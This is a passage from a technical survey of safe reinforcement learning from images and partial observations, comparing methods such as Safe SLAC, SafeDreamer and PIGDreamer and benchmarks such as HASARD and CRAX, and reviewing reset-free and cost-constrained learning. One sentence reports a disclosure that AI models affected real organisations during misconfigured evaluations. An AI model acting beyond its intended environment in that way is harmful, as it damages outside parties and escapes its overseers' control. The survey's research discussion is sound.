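Suppose PPO earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 50, and a constrained agent earns 15 at a cost of 25, which is exactly the budget. Dividing by PPO's results gives the agent a normalised reward of 0.75 and a normalised cost of 0.5. In a task where PPO's cost is 100, the same budget corresponds to a normalised cost of 0.25. An average normalised cost over several tasks therefore doesn't show whether the agent met the budget in any of them.

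The ratio also becomes very large if PPO earns little, so a single task can distort the average. An agent that earns half as much as PPO on five tasks and ten times as much on a sixth has an average normalised reward of 2.1. Hogewind and colleagues had this problem with DoggoGoal1, so they show their results both with and without that task.

### Safe SLAC step by step

Safe SLAC, by Hogewind and colleagues, adds a safety cost to stochastic latent actor-critic (SLAC), which Alex Lee and colleagues published in 2020. Safe SLAC combines a world model with soft actor-critic. The world model compresses the agent's past observations and actions into a latent state z of 232 numbers, which replaces the belief.

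The agent first acts at random for 60,000 steps, and the algorithm trains the world model on the resulting data. The algorithm then repeats a five-stage loop.

1. Act in the simulator and store each image, action, reward and cost.
2. Train the world model on stored sequences of ten steps, so that it can predict the next image, reward and cost.
3. Train a reward critic Q_r and a safety critic Q_c to estimate the future reward and future cost of each action.
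4. Change the policy to favour actions with a high value of Q_r(z, a) − λ Q_c(z, a), plus a bonus for randomness that keeps the agent exploring.
5. Adjust the Lagrange multiplier λ as usual, based on the cost of the agent's training episodes.

In step 2, x is the image, and training minimises

−log p(x′ | z′) − log p(r′ | z′) − log p(c′ | z′) + D( q(z′ | x′, z, a) ‖ p(z′ | z, a) ),

where the dashes mark the next step. The first three terms are small if the model gave a high probability to the image, reward and cost that actually followed. The fourth measures how much two estimates of the next latent state differ, one made after seeing the new image and one made before. The model thus learns to predict and then correct, as in the belief update. Hogewind and colleagues added the third term, so that the latent state also retains what matters only for the cost.

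Earlier work on fully observable tasks adjusted λ using the safety critic's average prediction. Hogewind and colleagues found that the critic's errors were large enough to prevent the agent from learning a safe policy. They attribute these errors to the agent's limited view, old data, and the critic learning from its own estimates. For example, if the true cost is 30, the critic's estimate is 20 and the budget is 25, λ falls when it should rise. Hogewind and colleagues therefore adjust λ using the total cost of real training episodes.

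This also avoids the mismatch between the undiscounted budget and the critic's discounted estimates. The critic discounts by 0.995 per decision, and each decision lasts two steps. If an agent spreads a cost of 25 evenly over 500 decisions, even a perfect critic would estimate the cost at about 9. But the policy still depends on the critic to distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones, so the critic's errors still harm the policy.

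### The 2022 results

Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on six Safety Gym tasks, with three random seeds each, and compared it with the published results for LAMBDA, which As and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 and met the cost budget on nearly every task. On PointGoal2, it needed about 40% more training steps to match LAMBDA's reward, then kept improving up to 2 million steps. LAMBDA had trained for only 1 million steps, but its reward had already levelled off by then.

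On DoggoGoal1, Safe SLAC got far more reward than the other methods but slightly exceeded the cost limit. Tripling the learning rate of λ made the agent safer and reduced its reward. This is a reasonable fix, but it required someone to notice the excess cost and tune the algorithm for that task. The paper also gives the original learning rate as 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the main text and 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the appendix, and this hundredfold difference matters because the results are sensitive to that setting.

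Safe SLAC was safe on PointPush1, but both it and LAMBDA received little reward. Hogewind and colleagues attribute this to the box blocking the camera's view while the robot pushes it. Agents with other sensors received much more reward, which supports this explanation.

The design of the memory also affected reward on PointGoal2. SLAC originally gave its policy a short window of recent images and actions. Replacing that window with the latent state increased reward, and both versions ended up safe.

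### LAMBDA and SafeDreamer

LAMBDA makes more use of its world model. It draws several versions of the model, all plausible given the data, and simulates the agent's behaviour in each. It then trains the reward critic on the best predicted reward and the safety critic on the worst predicted cost. If five versions predict costs of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 27, LAMBDA uses 27, which exceeds a budget of 25 even though the average is 18.2. Using the worst cost protects against errors in any one version, but the agent may leave much of its budget unused. The simulations also take time. A million steps on PointGoal1 took 13 hours 20 minutes with LAMBDA and 10 hours 14 minutes with Safe SLAC.

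In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) criticise Safe SLAC for using its world model only to summarise the past. One version of their own agent also uses its world model to plan before every action.

1. Propose many sequences of actions, some at random and some from a policy trained only for reward.
2. Predict each sequence's reward and cost in the world model, and scale the cost up to the length of a full episode.
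3. If enough sequences are within the budget, keep those with the most reward. Otherwise, keep those with the least cost.
4. Propose new sequences similar to those kept, and repeat.

The agent carries out the first action of the final plan and then plans again. The scaling in step 2 makes the agent cautious. If a 15-step sequence includes one step in a hazard, the estimate for 1,000 steps is 67, well over a budget of 25, although that step uses only 1 unit of the budget.

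A second version also subtracts λ times the predicted cost when it ranks the safe sequences. A third trains a policy on imagined sequences and runs faster because it doesn't plan during use. Huang, Ji and colleagues claim near-zero costs on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using either images or sensor readings. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a learned video model to safe training for large models that turn images and instructions into robot actions.

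### Training with access to the true state

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train their *PIGDreamer* agent with privileged information, their term for data about the hidden state, but the finished agent acts only on camera images. They presented the method at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

PIGDreamer trains two world models side by side. One receives camera images, and the other receives data such as the robot's speed and the relative positions of the hazards and the goal. The policy always chooses actions based on the first model's latent state, so it never depends on anything the camera can't provide. The second model helps in three ways.

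- Training pulls the camera model's latent state towards one based on both the image and the privileged data. This encourages the camera model to keep whatever it can infer about the hazards.
- The parts that predict reward and cost also receive privileged data.
- So do the two critics.

The algorithm trains the policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps. At each step, the policy picks an action using the camera model, and both models predict what follows. After training, the designer keeps only the camera model and the policy.

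### What the theorem about critics establishes

Huang, Wang and colleagues support their design with a theorem. Let V*(s) be the best expected reward for an agent that can always see the state, and let

V_asym(b) = Σ b(s) V*(s)

be its average over a belief b. Let V_sym(b) be the best expected reward for an agent that has only its observations. The theorem says that V_asym(b) ≥ V_sym(b) for every belief. The reason is simple: an agent that sees the state can pick the best action for each state, while the other agent has to pick one action for all the states it considers possible.

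When the wet-floor robot has a broken sensor and a penalty of 2.2 for each wet crossing, its best choice is the detour, so V_sym is 0.4. A robot that could see the floor would cross when it was dry and take the detour when it was wet, so V_asym is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82.

The theorem shows only that seeing the state is never a disadvantage, so it doesn't support the conclusion by Huang, Wang and colleagues that critics with access to the state lead to better policies. The robot with the broken sensor can't earn 0.82 however it trains, and a critic that gave it this value would be wrong.

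They also conclude that training without the state makes an agent underestimate risk. They base this on applying the same inequality to cost, but a safe agent minimizes cost, and replacing the maximum with a minimum reverses the inequality. An agent that sees every hazard can avoid more of them, so its lowest possible cost is at most that of the agent with a camera. A critic based on the agent that sees every hazard would therefore underestimate the camera agent's risk.

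PIGDreamer's actual critics don't have this flaw. They estimate the future reward and cost of the camera-only policy, and the privileged data are just an extra input. If h is the agent's history and V the value of its current policy, then

V(h) = Σ b(s) V(h, s),

where b is the belief after h. Averaging the critic's estimates over the hidden states gives the right value for an agent that can't see them, and each estimate is easier to learn because the critic knows where the hazards are.

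When Huang, Wang and colleagues removed only the step that aligns the latent states, the agent did little better than one trained without any privileged data. Most of the benefit came from this step, which trains the camera model's representation, and the critics mattered less than one might expect from the theorem.

### PIGDreamer's results

The main tests cover five tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and three from Guard, another simulated safety benchmark. Each agent trained for 4 million steps, and evaluation used ten episodes. The cost budget was only 2 per episode. The summary results for Safety-Gymnasium come from three training runs per task. The table gives the averages for Guard, where a four-legged or humanoid robot must reach goals.

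| Method | Uses privileged data in training | Reward | Cost | Training time compared with SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | no | 4.52 | 4.24 | 1.00 |
| Distillation from a teacher | yes | 1.08 | 11.87 | 1.43 |
| Informed-Dreamer | yes | 3.27 | 4.43 | 1.10 |
| Scaffolder | yes | 3.38 | 4.67 | 1.69 |
| PIGDreamer | yes | 10.68 | 4.59 | 1.28 |

PIGDreamer's reward was 136% higher than SafeDreamer's, at almost the same cost. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from one task, in which the four-legged robot must avoid fixed hazards. All five methods exceeded the cost budget on average, mainly because of the humanoid, for which even PIGDreamer's cost was 10.56.

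The other three methods earned less reward than SafeDreamer, even though they had more information in training. In distillation, for example, a teacher that sees the state shows a student what to do. But a teacher that can see the floor never needs a second sensor reading, so the student never learns to take one. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* presents a more recent method that tries to avoid this by training teacher and student together and keeping the teacher's behaviour close to the student's. Its tests cover memory tasks and control with noisy observations.

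Huang, Wang and colleagues report two sets of Safety-Gymnasium results for PIGDreamer, and the numbers don't match. One set comes from a comparison with methods that don't use a world model, and the other comes from a comparison with distillation.

| Task | Reward, first comparison | Cost, first comparison | Reward, second comparison | Cost, second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 17.4 | 0.9 |
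| PointButton1 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| PointPush1 | 15.6 | 0.4 | 17.1 | 1.2 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 18.2 | 6.8 | 11.0 | 1.2 |

In the first comparison, PIGDreamer exceeds its budget of 2 on three of the four tasks, by a factor of six on PointButton1. In the second, it essentially meets the budget on all four. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the support for its claim of near-zero cost depends on which comparison one trusts.

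On PointPush1, PIGDreamer earned a reward of at least 15.6 with a single onboard camera, while the best of the four methods without a world model earned 4.8. The box therefore doesn't make the task impossible for a robot with a camera.

On PointButton1, a task with moving obstacles, PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer. Huang, Wang and colleagues then let an agent use the privileged data both in training and while acting, and it still did no better. They conclude that these data add nothing useful to the camera images in that task.

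### Is privileged access realistic?

Huang, Wang and colleagues give two answers in their introduction to the objection that the true state is available only in a simulator. Developers often have more sensors in training than in use, so a robot might practise in a laboratory with extra cameras and later work without them. Many developers also train robots in simulators before transferring them to the real world, so they might as well use the true state there.

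Both answers are fair, but they justify the idea more than the evidence for it. Extra cameras would measure part of the state, with some error, while PIGDreamer's privileged data were exact. Its trained agents were also run only in the simulator, where the images looked just like those in training.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a real robot arm on cooking tasks. They distinguish two reasons why a world model may miss a danger. Images may not show the relevant quantity, such as the temperature of a pan, or a failure may be visible once it happens but impossible to predict from earlier images. They compared models that use images alone with models that also use touch or heat readings. Their remedies made the arm safer but also more cautious.

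### Newer vision benchmarks

Safety Gym's visual tasks mostly involve driving around obstacles on a flat floor. For more variety, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built the six tasks in *HASARD* on the engine of the video game Doom. An agent may have to climb down a cave without falling too far, leap between platforms above lava, or fire rockets at moving enemies without hitting neutral characters nearby. It sees in first person with a 90-degree field of view. Each episode starts from a random configuration, and each task has three difficulty levels.

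The experiments compared six versions of PPO, with 500 million training steps and five seeds each. The most reliable version set λ with a PID controller, a standard tool from control engineering. The usual update responds to the accumulated excess cost. A PID controller also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing, so it can adjust λ before it overshoots. On the easiest level of the rocket task, the PID version earned a reward of 43.3 at a cost of 5.0, compared with 29.1 at a cost of 5.6 for the usual update. PPO without a constraint earned 78.6 at a cost of 41.1.

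In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved the whole simulation onto graphics processors. Their benchmark runs 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium at its fastest, so they could run most experiments with ten seeds. It has eight tasks and a budget of 25. Agents can use sensor readings, a camera on the robot, or an external camera.

Camera images made learning much harder. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four methods learned anything useful from images, even at the lowest difficulty. On the other three, every method earned the most reward with sensor readings, less with the robot's own camera, and the least with the outside camera. The constrained methods also had more trouble meeting the budget with images. None of the four methods has a world model, so the results don't show how SafeDreamer or PIGDreamer would perform.

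### Which results are comparable

| Study | Tasks with images | Budget | Training steps | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogewind and colleagues (Safe SLAC) | 6 in Safety Gym | 25 | up to 2 million on PointGoal2 | 3 |
| Huang, Wang and colleagues (PIGDreamer) | 5 in Safety-Gymnasium, 3 in Guard | 2 | 4 million | 3 |
| Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (HASARD) | 6, on 3 levels | differs by task | 500 million | 5 |
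| Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (CRAX) | 8, on the lowest level | 25 | 500 million | 10 |

Scores from different rows aren't comparable. Even the tasks CRAX takes from Safety-Gymnasium usually have more goals and denser hazards than the originals, and Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues warn against comparing the scores.

Some comparisons within a study are also unequal. PIGDreamer had a cost budget of 2, while the methods without a world model had a budget of 25. On CarGoal1, CPO, which has no world model, earned a reward of 23.2 at a cost of 28.2, while PIGDreamer earned 14.5 at a cost of 4.2. PIGDreamer may be worse at learning this task, or it may have given up reward to meet its stricter limit.

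Huang, Wang and colleagues also retrained Safe SLAC, which failed on PointPush1 and RacecarGoal1 and often exceeded the budget. They used the lower budget, made each action last four steps instead of two, and took the learning rate for λ from the appendix of the original paper. If the rate in that paper's text is the correct one, theirs was a hundred times too high, which could explain some of the failure.

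Tuning can matter more than the choice of safety method. On CRAX's box-pushing task, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues lowered a setting, unrelated to safety, that limits how much PPO changes its policy in each update. This raised the rewards of three constrained methods from 25–34 to about 81, above the previous best method. These agents used sensor readings, but there is no reason to expect agents with cameras to be less sensitive to tuning.

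### Poor perception or poor control

An agent with a camera may hit a hazard because it failed to recognise the hazard or because it steered badly after recognising it. Average reward and cost look the same in both cases, so researchers have to change one part of the problem at a time to find the cause.

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy made the images easier to read. When they coloured every object by type in a task about collecting weapons, the PID agent earned 21% more reward at a similar cost. When they added distance to the images in the cave task, reward rose by 34%. Poor perception was therefore limiting the agents' reward. But the second test used PPO without a constraint, so it doesn't show whether better perception makes an agent safer.

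Another experiment kept the images the same and changed the order of training. In a task about collecting health items, agents that first practised on the two easier levels earned a reward of 18.8 on the hardest level, while agents that trained only on that level for the same total time earned 6.7. Both groups kept their cost below 5. Since both groups used the same images, what the agents could see wasn't the main limit. However, the easier levels may have helped agents learn to recognise objects, so this test doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

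In CRAX, plain PPO trained from images failed on the same five tasks as the constrained methods. PPO ignores cost, so the cost budget can't have been the main obstacle on those tasks. On PointButton1, giving the agent exact, privileged data didn't help, which suggests that control was the problem, unless the data left out something important about the moving obstacles.

### Seeds, averages and harm during training

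Three seeds are too few for most of these comparisons. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues ran 20 seeds of each method on the lowest level of CRAX, using sensor readings, and checked how precise the average would have been with fewer. The 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the average with three seeds and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The intervals were wider when the methods used images. PIGDreamer's two rewards for CarGoal1, 14.5 and 17.4, differ by 2.9, almost six times the uncertainty of 0.5 stated for the first.

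The average cost can also be within budget when some runs exceed it. In the comparison by Huang, Wang and colleagues, the FOCOPS method had an average cost of 23.0 on PointPush1, within its budget of 25, but the spread was 21.1. If that spread is a standard deviation, at least one run must have gone over budget, because costs between 0 and 25 with that average can't vary so much.

None of these studies reports the cost of the worst episodes, and some evaluated too few episodes to measure it. If an agent has a serious accident in 5% of episodes, a test of ten episodes will miss it 60% of the time. The 128 episodes that Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues use would almost certainly reveal it. If the accident happens in only 1% of episodes, a test of 128 will still miss it about 28% of the time.

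The final results also leave out the harm done during training. Safe SLAC's first 60,000 steps are random, with no limit on cost. In HASARD, the PID agent first learned a risky way to collect items, then became too cautious, and only later found a policy with high reward and low cost. CRAX measures the average excess over the budget throughout training. In a task where a humanoid must stay below a speed limit, all four constrained methods that Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues measured met the budget at the end of training, but only FOCOPS met it throughout. P3O, the worst of the four, exceeded the budget by more than 100% on average. It also learned fastest overall, so a developer who looked only at speed and final cost might well have chosen it.

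## Experiments on unseen instances and with fewer resets

Safety Gym and its successors create a new layout at every reset, so an agent never runs out of training instances. A developer with access to only five buildings has just five instances to train on. To study this case, researchers train agents on a fixed number of instances and test them on others, with no further learning.

### Lava in small grids

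*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment that counted accidents separately from other failures. An agent moves through a 5 × 5 grid with one lava cell and one goal cell. Reaching the goal earns 1, stepping into the lava loses 1, and either ends the episode. An episode also ends after 50 steps, with a reward of zero. The paper treats stepping into lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure. The training and test grids come from the same distribution, but no grid appears in both sets.

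In the "Full" version, the agent sees the entire grid. In the "Reveal" version, it starts with part of the map and uncovers the rest through a 3 × 3 view as it moves. The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each agent trained for a million episodes, and the results are averages over nine random seeds.

Catastrophes persisted after the agents had solved their training grids. The standard agent still stepped into lava in new grids after training on 1,000 others. No method solved every test grid, and agents that failed often stepped into lava rather than running out of time.

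An agent, a goal and a lava cell can be placed on 25 squares in 13,800 ways, ignoring any walls, so 1,000 training grids cover about 7% of them. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work on similar grids in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 grids.

Hiding part of the map lowered the success rate in new grids but hardly changed the catastrophe rate. This makes sense if the 3 × 3 view is centred on the agent, because it then includes every cell the agent could enter next. The agent could see the lava before entering it but had not learned to avoid it wherever it appeared. The epistemic POMDP describes this kind of uncertainty.

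### Ensembles and a learned blocker

One remedy was an ensemble of nine networks, trained separately from different random starting points. The agent averages their estimates before it chooses an action. Suppose eight networks estimate the value of moving left into lava at −0.8 and the ninth at +0.9. An agent using only the ninth network might walk into the lava, but the average is −0.61. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all nine networks share, and they may well share some because they all learn from the same grids.

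The other remedy was a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in new grids. During training, the researchers stored every state and action with a label for whether a catastrophe followed, and they later trained the classifier on these records.

1. The agent proposes the action with the highest estimated value.
2. If the classifier's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is above a threshold, the agent proposes its next-best action instead.
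3. If the classifier rejects every action, the episode ends.

Both remedies significantly reduced catastrophes, even with very few training grids. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker solved fewer new grids than the standard agent. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker rejected too many harmless actions. Carr and colleagues derive their shields from a model of the environment, whereas the blocker learns from a limited set of grids, so on new grids it can block harmless actions or allow catastrophic ones.

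### Dangers that start several steps earlier

The blocker can stop only actions that immediately cause a catastrophe, which is enough in a grid where the agent enters the lava in a single step. But in CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels, the agent has to jump over lava to reach a coin. A bad jump lands it in the lava several steps later, and it can't change course in mid-air.

Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of levels, with 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They simplified the game by removing every obstacle except lava. Combining the five agents' choices helped slightly with 10 training levels, but overall it was not significantly safer than using one agent. Agents again did much worse in new levels than in the levels they trained on.

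They then tried to predict catastrophes so that the agent could call a person for help. The warning signal combined the average of the five agents' value estimates with the disagreement among them. In 1,000 new levels, including disagreement improved predictions one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less with more training levels, and predictions ten steps ahead were much less accurate. In this game, the agent has usually already jumped one step before it reaches the lava, so a warning would have to come earlier, when it is less reliable, for a person to be able to help.

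### How many training instances are enough?

An agent trained on a single instance of a task can do well without learning which features matter. In another task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms to cross a bridge over lava, then moved the bridge up or down by one cell. The agents received 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step. In the new grid, the two algorithms' average returns were −72.5 and −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The agents could see the entire grid, so partial observability did not cause these failures.

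Training on several instances in a fixed order doesn't help much either. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen games, describes agents that always started at the same first level and moved to the next when they succeeded. They became competent at the first several levels in most games but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

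The number of training instances an agent needs depends on how much the instances vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 training levels were enough for agents to perform similarly on training and test levels in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid tasks, but that the more varied Procgen games required over 10,000.

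A small gap in average performance can hide a large difference in safety. Suppose an agent succeeds in 99% of training episodes and 97% of test episodes on new levels, and every failure is an accident. The success rates differ by only two percentage points, but accidents are three times as common on the new levels.

Generating more levels helps only if they resemble those the agent will meet later. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) found in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* that, for some games, training on generated levels let agents succeed in new levels from the same generator. The agents' performance on human-designed levels depended heavily on the generator's design.

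### High success rates with unsafe behaviour

Song's navigation study, which draws an indoor scene for each episode, shows how a success rate can fail to measure safety. PPO succeeded on 96.75% of new routes through familiar scenes, where success means stopping within 0.2 metres of the goal. Collisions end an episode only after 200 steps in collision, so an agent could collide on 199 steps and still succeed.

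Song also compared PPO with an agent that imitated the shortest paths. The imitator did better on routes it had trained on, but PPO reached the goal more often on new routes and in 14 unseen scenes. Song suspects that PPO combines parts of its failed attempts, whereas the imitator has no failed attempts to learn from. If so, the mistakes that a safe training method tries to prevent may also help an agent learn to handle new situations. Outside a simulator, where mistakes can do harm, a designer may have to choose between fewer accidents in training and better behaviour later.

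The more recent *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) directly compares success with safety in robot policies that act on images and written instructions. It checks simulated episodes for excessive force, disturbed objects and similar violations. Fifteen policies for tabletop tasks had success rates above 90%, but 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful episodes included at least one violation. These figures don't separate familiar scenes from new ones, so they help show how to measure safety but not whether it transfers to new scenes.

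### A cost budget in unseen layouts

None of these experiments has a cost budget. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent with a cost budget in new environments. According to the paper, earlier methods enforced safety constraints only when the test tasks closely matched the training tasks. The paper's agent, SCARED, plays several episodes in the same unfamiliar environment. Its network stays fixed, but the agent remembers the observations, actions, rewards and costs of earlier episodes. Each reset returns the agent to the start without clearing what it has learned about the layout.

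In one task, the agent must find a goal in a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles. It can observe its own position but not the goal or the obstacles, so it discovers an obstacle only by stepping on it and incurring a cost of 1. Goals and obstacles tend to be near the centre in training and near the edge in testing. Moeini and colleagues chose this arrangement because an agent can often handle a new position between familiar ones by blending what it already does for those. A second task has a similar layout and uses simulated robots that cannot sense obstacles at a distance.

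The budget d applies to the expected cost of every episode separately. During training, the agent maximises

total expected reward − λ Σ max(expected cost of episode k − d, 0),

where the sum runs over the episodes. If the budget is 5 and two episodes have expected costs of 8 and 2, an ordinary sum of the differences from the budget would be zero. Here the excess of 3 still counts. The multiplier λ rises when the most costly episode is over budget and falls when it is under.

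Moeini and colleagues report that reward rose and cost fell as the agent gained experience in each new environment, and that nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. They also gave the agent its budget as an input and varied it from 1 to 10 in the grid. Larger budgets led to bolder exploration and more reward. The alternatives did worse. An agent trained to imitate the learning process of another algorithm did fairly well in the grid, but its costs didn't fall in the robot task. SafeMeta, which adjusts its network in each new environment, didn't reduce violations.

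This is encouraging evidence that a learned agent can stay within a cost budget in layouts unlike those it trained on. But the agent has to incur costs to learn. It can't see the obstacles, so no policy could explore the grid in the first episode and be sure of zero cost. It also needs to receive its costs after training, which many robots can't do. Moeini and colleagues prove that their training rule leads to a policy that meets the constraints, but the algorithm can measure costs only in the training environments, so the evidence for new layouts comes from the experiments.

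### Learning to return to the start

An agent can also be unsafe because it relies on someone else to rescue it. The experiments so far test whether safe behaviour transfers to new instances, and the simulator resets the environment after every failure. Experiments with fewer resets usually keep the same environment and measure how often the agent needs outside help to continue learning.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) jointly trained a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return to the starting conditions. The reset policy can also block the forward policy's actions.

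1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's critic estimates how well the agent could get back to the start after that action.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over. This is an early abort.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the action and continues until the episode's time limit, when the reset policy takes over.
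5. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the agent asks for a manual reset.

If the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for returning to the start and 0 otherwise, the critic estimates the probability that it will return. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the test, so the agent can explore further from the start.

The threshold limits the risk of each action, but risk can still accumulate over many actions. Suppose the wet-floor robot can't get up after a fall, and always falls if it crosses a wet floor. After a "dry" reading, it has a 90.3% chance of being able to return, so a threshold of 0.9 allows it to cross. If it crosses ten floors in different halls, each after a "dry" reading, the probability that it needs rescuing at least once is 64%.

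Eysenbach and colleagues used five simulated tasks.

| Task | What the agent can't undo | What mainly earns reward for the reset policy |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | nothing | ball close to its starting position |
| Push a puck to a target | knocking the puck out of reach | puck close to its starting position |
| Run along a 14-metre cliff | going over the edge | being upright and close to the start |
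| Walk along a 6-metre cliff | going over the edge | being upright and close to the start |
| Insert a peg into a hole | nothing | peg in the hole |

In the puck task, the agent learned somewhat more slowly than a comparison agent with a manual reset after every episode, but it eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets. In the cliff-running task, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned substantially more reward. Early aborts probably helped because the comparison agent spent much of its training time stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

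More attempts at returning avoided more manual resets but could reduce reward. In a separate test with the puck, one attempt reduced manual resets by 64%. Four attempts reduced them by a further factor of 2.5, or about 86% in total, and lost less than a quarter of the reward. In the cliff-running task, extra attempts brought manual resets close to zero without reducing reward.

The ball task involved nothing irreversible, but learning without any resets still failed. Once the agent had caught the ball, it earned the most reward by keeping the ball in the cup, so it never practised catching it from below. The reset policy solved this by dropping the ball again. In the peg task, the two policies swapped roles. The forward policy pulled the peg out, and the reset policy learned to put it back from further and further away. An agent that practised only insertion never solved the task.

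Some manual resets are unavoidable with this method because the agent can't recognise a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed rescuing. The method also needs reliable estimates. With a single critic network, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many manual resets, so most experiments used 20 networks and aborted if any one of them gave a low estimate.

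Eysenbach and colleagues trained and tested each agent in the same environment. An agent that needs few resets there could still be unsafe in a new building. Its critic could overestimate the agent's chance of returning, just as Kenton and colleagues' networks overestimated the value of stepping into lava.

### Learning on a real car

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar veto to keep an agent within a cost budget while it learns. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a safe, cautious policy trained in a simulator or on stored data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent took that action and then followed the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 5, a cost so far of 2 and an estimate of 3.5, the total would be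 5.5 and the agent would have to switch to the cautious policy.

Leave No Trace has to learn from failures how to return to a starting state, whereas SOOPER needs a safe fallback policy from the beginning. This requirement lets Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training episode meets the limit on expected cost, provided that the fallback is safe and the uncertainty estimates are sound.

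In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the cautious policy under the wrong dynamics and then let the agent learn under the correct ones. SOOPER met the cost limit throughout training on all five. They also trained a remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout training and earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy.

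The car experiment is stronger evidence than a simulation because the agent learned on the physical car, with real delays and noise. But an external motion-capture system tracked the car, so the agent didn't have to work out the car's position from an onboard camera. Wendl and colleagues tested a version that used the last three camera images to balance a pole, but only in simulation.

SOOPER still depends on resets, since each episode begins from a new starting state. Wendl and colleagues describe safe learning from one continuous run, without resets, as a crucial problem for future work. ENPIRE's robot arms restore their own workspace between attempts, which removes some manual work, but training still consists of separate attempts.

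### What a reset cannot restore

A reset returns only the modelled environment to its starting state. In the cliff tasks, the reset policy earns its reward mainly for standing upright near the starting point. A robot with the same reward could break a vase, return to the starting point and count as fully reset even though the vase is still broken.

Simulators hide the damage an agent causes because each reset undoes it. In the box-pushing task of Leike and colleagues, the agent earns reward only for reaching a goal quickly. A separate score, which the agent never sees, subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Both algorithms learned to earn high reward without taking the box's final position into account. Each reset put the box back, but in a real warehouse a box pushed into a corner would stay there.

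Leike and colleagues suggest discouraging irreversible actions in general. This would protect the vase, but an action can be harmful even if the agent can reverse its own movements. For example, a robot that bumps into someone can back away, but that doesn't undo an injury. Effects can also spread beyond the intended environment. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had affected real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and restarting an evaluation doesn't undo such effects.

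Even when a person can repair the damage, some repairs cost much more than others. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a broken wine glass and a block pushed out of reach as equally bad, because each requires one manual reset. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own cost. The cost function in a constrained POMDP could do this by assigning a higher cost to breaking the glass than to pushing the block out of reach.

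A robot with imperfect sensors may also fail to detect that a reset is incomplete. In a simulator, the program can directly compare the current state with the starting state, but a real robot must infer both from its observations. If the wet-floor robot starts in a dry hall and spills water on the way back, its sensor will still read "dry" one time in five.
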